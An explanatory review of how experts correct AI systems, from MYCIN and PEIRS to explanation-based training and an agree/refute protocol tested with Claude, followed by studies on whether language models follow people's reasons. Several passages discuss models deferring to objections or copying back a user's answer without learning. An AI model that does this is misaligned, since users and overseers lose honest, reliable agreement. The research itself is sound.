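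*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (1978) describes three programs that shared one set of rules. One used the rules to advise doctors, another used them to explain the advice, and a third let experts update them. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program that helped a doctor with no programming skills find and repair a fault. Davis treats explanation as the necessary first step, because experts have to see what a system already contains before they can correct it.

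In Davis's example, an expert objected that MYCIN had wrongly suggested *Pseudomonas*. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible. The expert accepted the rule but said it shouldn't have applied, because MYCIN should have identified the organism's family as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have identified the family and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert found nothing wrong with either, so a rule had to be missing. TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would identify the family in a patient like this. Davis points out that this request is much easier to answer than one to discuss blood infections in general, and can bring out a rule the expert has never put into words.

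The expert typed a rule with two conditions in English. TEIRESIAS matched single words instead of analysing the grammar, and turned the two conditions into four, one of which was that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. But it displayed its interpretation before using the rule, and the expert corrected it with a few short commands. The example was easier than a real fault would be, because Davis had created the problem by deleting one of MYCIN's rules and knew that a single rule would repair it.

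MYCIN's explanation was part of the model, as with the additive model for pneumonia, so a doctor who added a rule changed MYCIN's advice for every later patient the rule applied to.

### Why hand-written rules did not spread

Such a set of rules could take experts and programmers years to build, and it became harder to maintain as it grew. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, lists several kinds of knowledge that the system stored in the same form, generally without distinguishing between them. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" states a cause, "all *E. coli* are Gram-negative rods" is part of a definition, and the link between meningitis outbreaks and crowded housing is a correlation. Someone who wants to change a rule needs to know which kind it is. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* adds that such rules condense an understanding of disease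 that the system doesn't contain, so MYCIN could display a rule but couldn't justify it.

The developers also thought the method suited only narrow problems with a limited vocabulary. MYCIN chose from a list of 120 organisms but had rules linking evidence to only 25. Although studies had found its decisions excellent, the developers never ran their planned test on hospital wards, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. They attribute this to what they learned about introducing such a system into hospitals, so the labour of writing rules was not the only obstacle.

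Correction by experts can remain in use for decades when the field is narrow enough. PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s, interpreted laboratory results. A pathologist read each conclusion and the rules behind it, and if either was wrong, the pathologist supplied a correction that became a new rule or exception. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, report that PEIRS grew from about 200 rules to 950 in some 120 working days, although the pathologist had no programming experience. Its conclusion and its reasons were both right about 92% of the time. A commercial successor had interpreted reports on about seven million patients by 2013 and stayed in use until October 2022.

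Unlike trained models, PEIRS formed no rules of its own, so it could never produce a conclusion its pathologist hadn't taught it. Its vocabulary was also nearly fixed. If two patients needed different conclusions but looked identical in that vocabulary, no rule could separate them. The bank's model likewise can't tell study loans from other debts.

### Marking what a model should ignore

A neural network has no rules for an expert to edit, but an expert can still say which features it shouldn't use. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned such statements into part of the training. Training normally reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. They added a penalty for using the wrong features:

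loss = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · gₙd)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct answer for case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to answer k. The last term, also standard, keeps the network's trained numbers θ small.

The middle term contains the person's reasons. Aₙd is 1 if the person has marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙd measures how much the network's output (the sum of its log-probabilities) responds to a small change in that feature. A network that reacts strongly to a marked feature gets a large penalty, so training pushes it to reach the right answers some other way. Unmarked features add nothing to this term. Ross and his co-authors used a penalty instead of deleting the marked features because people sometimes mark the wrong ones.

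The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey patch in one corner. In the training pictures the shade of the patch revealed the digit, but in the test pictures it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. It labelled one 7 as a 3 because of the patch. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on digits without patches.

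λ₁ sets how much the marks count. Engineers normally choose such a number by keeping the value that gives the best accuracy on data held back from training, but that doesn't work here. If those data contain the same misleading patches, the best value will be one that lets the network use them. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the penalties for wrong answers and for wrong reasons are about equal. If λ₁ is much too large, the network does no better than guessing.

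When nobody knows which features to mark, one proposed method is to train a network, mark the features it relied on most, and train another that has to avoid them. After a few rounds, an expert can compare several networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, one extra round was enough to stop the network using the patches.

Marking a feature as irrelevant can't express what is wrong with the asthma rule, which Ross and colleagues mention as a motivation. Asthma is relevant, and the doctor objects only that the model counts it in the wrong direction. The researchers left it to future work to let people say in which direction a feature should count.

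### Correcting explanations one case at a time

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, made correction a repeated exchange that works with any kind of model. They called their program CAIPI, since caipirinhas contain limes and the program uses LIME. It goes through these steps:

1. The program picks a case that should be informative, predicts the answer, and uses LIME to show which parts of the case mattered.
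2. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the right answer.
3. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, the person marks the parts that shouldn't have mattered.
4. The program makes copies of the case in which it changes the marked parts at random but keeps the answer. It adds the copies to the training data and trains the model again.

The altered copies train the model to give the same answer whatever the marked part looks like. On pictures of clothing with misleading patches, a network trained without corrections got 48% of the test set right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above the 85% that Ross's penalty achieved on the same pictures.

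In that test a computer corrected every training picture, and its corrections were always right and complete. A person would have had to mark tens of thousands of pictures by hand. In a separate study, seventeen students watched a simple learner but didn't correct it. Without explanations, 35% believed it had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when its explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they didn't. The explanations helped the students judge the learner, but the study doesn't show whether people give good corrections.

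A correction also helps only if the model can represent the right rule. In another simulated test, Teso and Kersting tried to steer two classifiers towards one of two rules that fitted the data equally well. One moved clearly towards the rule the corrections favoured. The other, a type poorly suited to rules that use only a few features, hardly responded.

### Ratify, refute, revise, reject

In both methods the person is always right, and the machine has no way to object to a bad correction. Baskar and colleagues designed a protocol in which either side can disagree. Each side sends a prediction and an explanation for the same case. The recipient compares them with its own and replies with one of four labels:

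| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Revise or refute |
| **Predictions differ** | Revise or refute | Reject |

When the two sides agree on only the prediction or only the explanation, the recipient revises if it can change its own view so that both match. Otherwise it refutes. Every reply also contains the sender's current prediction and explanation.

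Suppose the credit union's model recommends refusing a man a loan because of his debts. The loan officer would also refuse him, but her reason is that he missed two card payments, since most of his debt is a study loan. She agrees with the model's prediction but not its explanation. She has no reason to change her mind, so she refutes and gives her own reason. The model has a feature for missed payments, so it can adjust its weights to make those payments account for the refusal, and it replies with a revision. The prediction and explanation now both match hers, so the officer ratifies, the model ratifies in return, and the session ends.

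A session is one-way intelligible for a participant who ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this holds for both participants, as it does here. Refuting alone no longer counts as evidence of intelligibility, because the label "refute" is as ambiguous as simply saying "wrong". Under the 2022 axiom, the 13 explanations the radiologist refuted were the ones known to be intelligible, whereas under the protocol only the other 17, which the radiologist accepted, count.

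The protocol also gives a poor mark to the most informative disagreements. If the officer thought, for her own reasons, that the man would repay, her prediction and her reasons would both differ from the model's, and she would have to reject. The session would then fail, even though she has the knowledge of study loans that the model lacks.

The labels also don't show why someone agreed. A program that copied back whatever the officer last wrote would produce the same labels as the model in the example. Baskar and colleagues describe such a "compliant machine" and count its sessions as two-way intelligible because they see them as a person teaching a machine. Their proof that the labels satisfy their axioms depends on the assumption that a participant who revises to agree performs better as a result, which fails if the officer is wrong.

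### The trial with Claude

Mestha and colleagues tried the protocol with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. In one task, the model diagnosed diseases from 20 chest X-rays and explained each diagnosis. In the other, it planned how to make 20 drug molecules and gave reasons for each plan. Each session covered one X-ray or molecule and had at most ten messages.

The researchers also used two stricter grades named after Michie's. A session is strongly intelligible for a participant who only ever ratifies or revises, and ultra-strongly intelligible if at least one of those replies is a revision. These are the numbers of sessions out of 20:

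| | X-rays | Drugs, controlled run | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Strong for the human side | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| Ultra-strong for the human side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultra-strong for the model | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Between 85% and 95% of sessions were two-way intelligible, but no person took part in the X-ray sessions. A database of radiologists' diagnoses and reports stood in for the human, and a language model decided whether Claude's explanation was consistent with the stored one. The database couldn't revise its answers, so its score of zero for ultra-strong intelligibility was certain in advance. The 19 X-ray sessions show that Claude's answers came to match the stored ones, but not that any radiologist understood them.

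The chemists could revise their views, but their zeros mean that neither did so in any session without also refuting or rejecting something. A chemist who first refuted a plan and was later persuaded wouldn't count, so the zeros don't prove that nobody learned anything. But in every session that was strong for the human side, both sides agreed at once. There were 12 such sessions among the first chemist's 19 two-way sessions and 7 among the second's 17. Claude may have proposed a plan that the chemist already had in mind, in which case neither learned anything from the other.

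More sessions were intelligible for the chemist with less training in chemistry and more in computing. The researchers attributed this to chance, because Claude could produce very different plans for the same molecule. There were only two chemists, and at least one of them was also an author of the paper, so the results are weak evidence of how chemists in general would fare.

The trial's version of the protocol was also more lenient than the original. Neither side could reject until the session had run for a minimum number of messages, so until then even a participant who disagreed with everything could only revise or refute. Any change from a participant's previous answer counted as a revision, whether or not it brought the two sides closer. If a model's answers varied from one attempt to the next, that random variation could be counted as revision.

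### Learning or giving way

The best evidence that Claude could use what people told it comes from the longer sessions. In seven of the 20 sessions in the controlled drug run, the two sides agreed only after exchanging refutations and revisions. But each refutation included the sender's own answer, so Claude could have reached agreement by repeating that answer.

In the controlled runs, the researchers let Claude revise its answers only if its accuracy on a separate set of cases improved. Its performance on test cases then rose as the sessions got longer. The researchers made no such check with the live chemists, so Claude could revise its answers without doing any better. Under the original performance axiom, such a revision is not evidence that the chemist's message was intelligible to Claude.

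To tell whether a model is learning from an objection or deferring to it, researchers would have to vary the reasons given. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) sets out a suitable comparison. A model answers a question and is then told, without reasons, that another assistant, or one specialised in the field, disagrees. If the model changes its answer more often than after a neutral prompt to think again, it is responding to the disagreement alone. In the drug task, researchers could send Claude the chemist's refutation with the real reason, with no reason and with a bad one. If Claude revised its answer equally often in all three cases, the reasons would have made no difference.

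The chemists may have deferred as well, since a person can approve a plausible plan without checking it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for the person, who always begins with a set challenge and runs a prescribed check on every answer before accepting it, rejecting it or asking again. If the rounds run out without a verdict, the answer counts as rejected. This would make quick agreement more trustworthy, but it takes more of the person's time and doesn't help the machine learn from the person.

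Even a revision made for the right reason may not carry over to later cases. Each label covers one molecule, so the labels can't show whether Claude would apply a chemist's correction to the next molecule with the same problem. PEIRS routinely reused corrections, because each one the pathologist made became a rule for later patients.

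## Whether computers can follow reasons given in ordinary language

PEIRS could reuse a pathologist's correction because the pathologist built it from features the program already had. But people normally give their reasons in sentences, with no fixed format. Many researchers have claimed that computers cannot understand such reasoning, and for most of the history of computing they had good grounds.

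In 1960 the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen, but the sentence doesn't give the size of either. Reasons depend on background knowledge in the same way. People also leave out premises they expect the listener to fill in, and they use words without exact limits, such as "frail" or "recent". Their reasons may be incomplete or mistaken, so a listener has to work out both what they meant and whether to believe it. TEIRESIAS avoided most of these problems by matching single words against a small medical vocabulary.

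### What two sentences leave out

Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia model with the asthma term still in it, and the model recommends sending a 70-year-old woman home. Her doctor overrides it and types, "She's asthmatic, and last time she was back within two days. Her daughter's away until Monday."

To make use of this note, a computer has to supply at least the following:

- The doctor is admitting the patient, and both sentences are reasons for that.
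- Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, although the hospital's records seem to show the opposite.
- "Last time" refers to an earlier chest infection, and "back" means that she returned to hospital because she had got worse.
- The daughter normally looks after her, and someone needs to be there at night in case she gets worse.
- The daughter's absence stops being a reason on Monday, but the asthma doesn't.
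- Either reason might have been enough alone, or the doctor might have needed both.

The doctor could also be wrong. Perhaps the woman came back last time because she reacted badly to an antibiotic. And the note may leave out what influenced the doctor most, such as how ill the patient looked, since people often misreport their own reasons.

A current language model can write a list much like this one on request, so the old argument about background knowledge is now much weaker. But writing a sensible list for an imaginary doctor is easier than following a real doctor's reasoning. Recent studies have tested whether computers can turn people's speech into an accurate record of their steps, use their reasons to predict their choices, and follow the reasoning of a particular person who is confused or mistaken.

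### Turning speech into steps

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, asked 640 people to say everything that went through their minds while they played the Game of 24. Players get four numbers and have to make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Given 4, 7, 8 and 8, someone might say, "Eight over eight is one, seven minus that, six, times four." Written as steps, this is

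{4, 7, 8, 8} → {4, 7, 1} → {4, 6} → {24}

Even here, a listener has to work out that "that" refers to the 1. If the player had started with "I need a six", the researchers would have recorded a subgoal, a step worked backwards from 24.

A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into code that drew the player's path. Another program checked the path for impossible steps, such as using a number that was no longer available, and sent faulty code back for correction up to five times. After removing recordings with nothing relevant in them, the researchers had 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

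Two of the researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand. To compare two versions of a path, they counted the changes needed to turn one into the other, relative to the size of the paths. All seven language models in the study agreed with the human coders significantly less than the human coders agreed with each other. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, came fairly close, and the models' paths generally looked sensible. Coding the 50 attempts took a person a little over eight hours, so coding the whole set by hand would have taken about 816 hours. Claude coded the whole set in less than two hours, for $74.

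The human standard was high because the two coders were among the study's authors and knew the coding scheme well. The Game of 24, however, makes the task unusually easy, because it has only four operations and a program can reject any step that breaks the rules. No program could check in this way whether "back within two days" means the patient had got worse.

### When thinking aloud is good evidence

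A correct transcript is useful only if people's words reflect their thinking. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out when think-aloud reports are valid. People should speak while working on the task, before they can forget or reconstruct anything. They should also say only what is already on their minds, because working out an explanation or justification can change how they do the task. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers met neither condition when they explained their choice of stockings. Even a valid report is incomplete, because people can't report influences they aren't aware of.

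Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether talking had changed how people played by giving some of the same problems to 60 people who were not asked to think aloud. These people solved 53% of the problems, compared with 49% for those who thought aloud, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also about seven seconds faster, averaging 118 seconds. The two groups mostly found the same problems hard. A meta-analysis of 94 earlier studies had also found no evidence that thinking aloud changes people's behaviour. These results are reassuring, but two groups could find the same problems hard and still approach them differently.

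Silence was a bigger practical problem. The researchers used a voice detector to prompt people who had gone quiet, but still had to discard 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant.

The doctor wrote her note after deciding, to justify the decision, so it isn't a think-aloud report. To find out how she reached the decision, a hospital would have to record her while she was still examining the patient. But the note can still give a good reason for the decision even if it doesn't record her thinking well, and a colleague can check that reason by phoning the daughter.

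### Using reasons to predict choices

A computer that can use someone's reasons should be better at predicting what that person will do next. Suppose Ann and Ben can each choose either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, and both take the certain money. Ann says, "I'd kick myself if I ended up with nothing." Ben says, "Another thousand wouldn't make much difference to me."

Next they choose between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Ann no longer has a safe option, so she may well choose the $4,000 gamble. Ben should stick with the $3,000, because both chances are a quarter of what they were and the extra $1,000 still matters little to him. Their first choices were identical, so an observer could have known to expect different second choices only from what Ann and Ben said.

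Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, tested this idea on 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote short programs that might describe how one of these people chose. The researchers tested each program on ten choices that weren't in the model's prompt, showed the model the best program so far and asked for a better one. They did this with the person's choices alone and again with the choices and the person's words. They scored the programs with the Bayesian information criterion:

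BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here n is the number of choices, L is the probability the program gives to the choices the person made, and k is the number of adjustable numbers in the program. A lower score is better, so the first term penalizes complicated programs.

Adding people's words to their choices improved the score for 43 of the 72 people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). It also changed the type of the best program for 50 people. Many programs written from choices alone calculated a value for each gamble and acted on the difference, U_A − U_B. With the words added, more than half of these were replaced by programs that first transformed and combined the gains, losses and chances within each gamble.

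The change of type is hard to interpret. Several types of program can fit the same choices about equally well, so two runs on choices alone might also have ended with different types. Xie and colleagues don't report how often that happens. They also didn't try giving the language model another person's words. If Ben's words had improved the predictions for Ann as much as her own did, that would mean her words worked as a general hint about gambling and not as her reasons. For 29 people the words didn't help at all, though a model newer than Llama 3.1, released in 2024, might have made better use of them.

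Accurate prediction doesn't require reasons. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on records of more than 10 million decisions made by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks from psychology experiments. The model, also called Centaur, predicted people's behaviour better than the best specialised model for each task. The researchers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition, but toned down that claim when the paper appeared in a journal in 2025. Pirolli (2025) objects in *Not Even Wrong* that this approach leads to a model of "behavior sans cognition".

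The objection seems right, at least for present purposes. A system like Centaur might learn that a certain doctor usually admits patients with asthma. It could predict most of her decisions and still miss that she would have sent this patient home if the daughter had been there. Better prediction is therefore weak evidence that a computer has followed someone's reasons, unless the prediction depends on the content of those reasons.

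### Following someone who is struggling

Students often can't explain their thinking even fairly clearly, as the gamblers could with their preferences, so a tutor has to follow their half-finished remarks. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested GPT-4.1 on recordings of ten chemistry students calculating quantities in chemical reactions. The recordings contained 630 remarks, each followed by a step that a tutoring program had marked right or wrong.

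Borchers and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to write what a novice student would say next. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model set out the whole problem and a solution in several steps. It also wrote a complete solution after "Let's get the second hint". On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical remarks score 1, the model's remarks scored 0.16 against the students' actual remarks. Giving it the problem, the student's previous entries and the tutoring program's feedback raised the score to only 0.19. Its remarks also followed from the previous remark much more closely than the students' did. Borchers and colleagues suggest that the model learned from experts' worked solutions, which leave out hesitation and wrong turns.

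GPT-4.1 also estimated the chance that the student's next step would be right:

| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average estimate | Steps the students got right | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last remark | 69% | 36% | 0.528 |
| The last remark, the problem, earlier entries and feedback | 83% | 36% | 0.572 |

Guessing would score an AUC of 0.5, so the model could barely tell which steps would succeed. More information made it slightly better at telling them apart but even more overconfident. The overconfidence depended partly on the form of the question. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 only the last remark and asked for a plain yes or no, it predicted success for 42% of the steps, not far from the true 36%.

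The study has no human comparison, and a chemistry teacher who had heard only "Two atoms" might not do much better. It covers only ten students and one subject, with short prompts and no special training. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 in December 2025, eight months after its release. The results are a good reason not to let that model guess what a student is thinking from a single remark, but they are weak evidence of what a model from late 2026 could do with a recording of the whole lesson.

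### Beliefs that are false

A tutor has to keep a student's mistaken beliefs separate from the facts. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether language models can do this with questions such as "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not p is true.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), a larger version of the study, tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o correctly identified what the user believed 98.2% of the time when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If a user tells ChatGPT they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes people use,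 ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of acknowledging the belief.

The same models did far better with other people's false beliefs. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer ones were right 95% of the time about a third person's false belief and 62.6% of the time about the user's own. So they could evidently distinguish a false belief from the facts, but often failed to when the user held it.

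In an August 2026 retest, Nguyen and Salim gave ten models with publicly available weights the same kind of question in 18 phrasings (*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, 2026). With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. This pattern makes sense if the models were checking the claim when they should have been reporting what the user had said. Someone who doubts a false claim is right, so a model that checks the claim will tend to answer yes.

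The models' written reasoning supports this. When the models checked the facts in their reasoning, they were right about false beliefs 25% of the time, compared with 76% when they didn't. Without added instructions, their accuracy on false claims with "believe" and similar verbs was 48.3%. It rose to 80.7% when Nguyen and Salim told them not to check the facts, and fell to 37.2% when Nguyen and Salim told them to check.

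Most of the failure therefore came from misreading the question, which is much less serious than being unable to represent a false belief. But a person wouldn't need the instruction, and even with it the models failed about one in five of the questions that contained the answer. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the strongest closed models.

### Retests on newer models

Harder tests of belief tracking use stories in which characters know different things. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Newer models have had mixed results on later tests.

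*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (January 2026) tested whether models notice when a character acts on something the character could not know. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best but fell short of people, and Gemini sometimes reported errors in stories that had none. The weaker models tended to answer from what they had read, without accounting for whether the character had access to it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone else a particular belief. Older models did worse when the goal was a belief about another person's belief, but newer ones seemed to do no worse at this than at creating a simple false belief.

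*Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* describes the most demanding retest, which repeated a 2023 test on models from 2026. The strictest score counts a question only if the test-taker answers every version of it correctly. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored 12.3. GPT-5.5 reached 67.4, and three other new models passed 60, while people scored 87.5. Models often got one version right and another wrong even though both required the same reasoning, whereas people scored almost the same on every version.

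Scores on stories may not carry over to ordinary use. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. His summary of his own and other users' experience is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it suggests that models can get better at solving problems without improving as much at following people's intentions.

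### Judgement that experts cannot fully put into words

Experts sometimes give short reasons because they can't say much more. A senior researcher may call a proposal unpromising and find it hard to explain why. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share this kind of judgement, using AI safety research proposals. Researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of researchers from another pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was 68% for strong preferences. Part of the rise comes from leaving out the weaker preferences, and some disagreements ended only because one person had misread a proposal, but the reasons people gave each other evidently contributed too.

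The final test has 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap between their scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that a researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, or in about 55 pairs, where guessing would get 46. Nearly all the other models scored too close to chance to be distinguished from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

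With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points, so the results are weak evidence of which model is better. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers, since Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and tools to form a considered opinion.

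Models also fall short when they write research proposals themselves. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared them with what people published in 2026. The proposals matched the topics that people went on to study, but rarely the concrete approaches.

Both studies measure whether a model reaches good judgements by itself, not whether it can follow an expert's reasons. Researchers could test that directly by showing a model the experts' discussions from TASTE and seeing whether its choices move towards theirs, as the experts' own choices moved towards each other's.

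### Learning from written reasons

A computer that follows a reason should be able to apply it to later cases. In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues released e-SNLI, an early dataset for teaching computers with written reasons. People added a reason to each of about 570,000 pairs of sentences, which were already labeled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For example, an adult holding a stick can't be empty-handed, because a stick takes up a hand. Neural networks trained on these reasons learned to write similar ones but didn't get better at choosing the label.

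Language models can use a written reason without further training. A correction the user types becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards in that conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on other conversations unless someone saves it and supplies it again. To make the correction permanent, developers can have the model rewrite its answers in response to written feedback and then train it on the improved versions. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2022 with only 100 pieces of feedback, and brought a version of GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising.

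Nguyen and Salim's experiment is a small example of correcting models in words. Adding one sentence against fact-checking raised accuracy by 32 points, and adding the opposite sentence lowered it by 11. The models were responding to the sentence's meaning, because just adding any sentence would not have moved accuracy in both directions.

This is a real advance on the bank's model, which couldn't use the officer's remark about study loans. A language model can read that remark and apply it to any file that lists the type of each debt. It is harder to know whether the model will apply it only where the officer would. If the doctor's note about her patient became a standing instruction, a model might admit every patient whose daughter is away.

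### A gap in performance or a lack of understanding

Optimists see all these failures as performance gaps that are closing. The strict belief score rose from 12.3 to 67.4 in about three years, adding one instruction fixed most of the problems with false beliefs, and the weakest results for students and gamblers come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. TASTE supports this view less, because almost every model scored close to chance on it.

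Sceptics reply that a computer can use words correctly without understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made the classic argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions. The man matches the shapes of the symbols and sends out answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Some critics answer that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man and rulebook, not to the man alone.

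Higher scores can't settle this dispute, because Searle already grants that the answers are perfect. Speith and colleagues propose that understanding is a set of abilities. A machine with all those abilities would then understand, but Searle would reject the definition.

A more modest, testable sceptical claim is that language models fall back on what people typically say and do instead of using what a particular person has said. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* gives this some support. Only 34% of the 41 models it tested were sensitive to what a character in a story knew. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks" than after "John looks in the", so patterns in language may explain part of what looks like reasoning about minds, in people as well as machines. But no model fully reproduced people's sensitivity to what the character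 knew.

To separate the two possibilities, researchers could collect notes from many doctors and ask a model to predict each doctor's decisions about new patients, changing only the note:

| Note the model sees | Result to expect if the model follows reasons |
|---|---|
| The doctor's own note | Better predictions than with no note |
| Another doctor's note for the same decision | Less improvement than with the doctor's own |
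| The same note in different words | The same predictions |
| The note with "Her daughter's staying all week" | Different predictions, but only where care at home matters |

The new patients should include some for whom the doctor's reasons lead to an unusual decision, because a model that relied on typical behaviour would get those wrong. The model should also have to act on the note, for example by raising the question of discharge again on Monday. *MuSeToM* (2026) points out that predicting what someone thinks is a different skill from using that prediction when dealing with them.

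Evidence from inside the models could also help show whether they follow reasons. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) traces how models separate a character's belief from reality, and finds that they handle a belief about another belief by reusing the mechanism for a simple belief. If researchers found a similar mechanism when a model reads a doctor's note, it would be harder to argue that the model was only imitating how doctors write.

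Existing studies have tested parts of this design. Nguyen and Salim reversed an instruction, and accuracy moved in the direction the words implied. Xie and colleagues compared predictions with and without people's words but never swapped one person's words for another's. The 2026 belief retest varied the form of the question, and even the best models still gave inconsistent answers where people did not.
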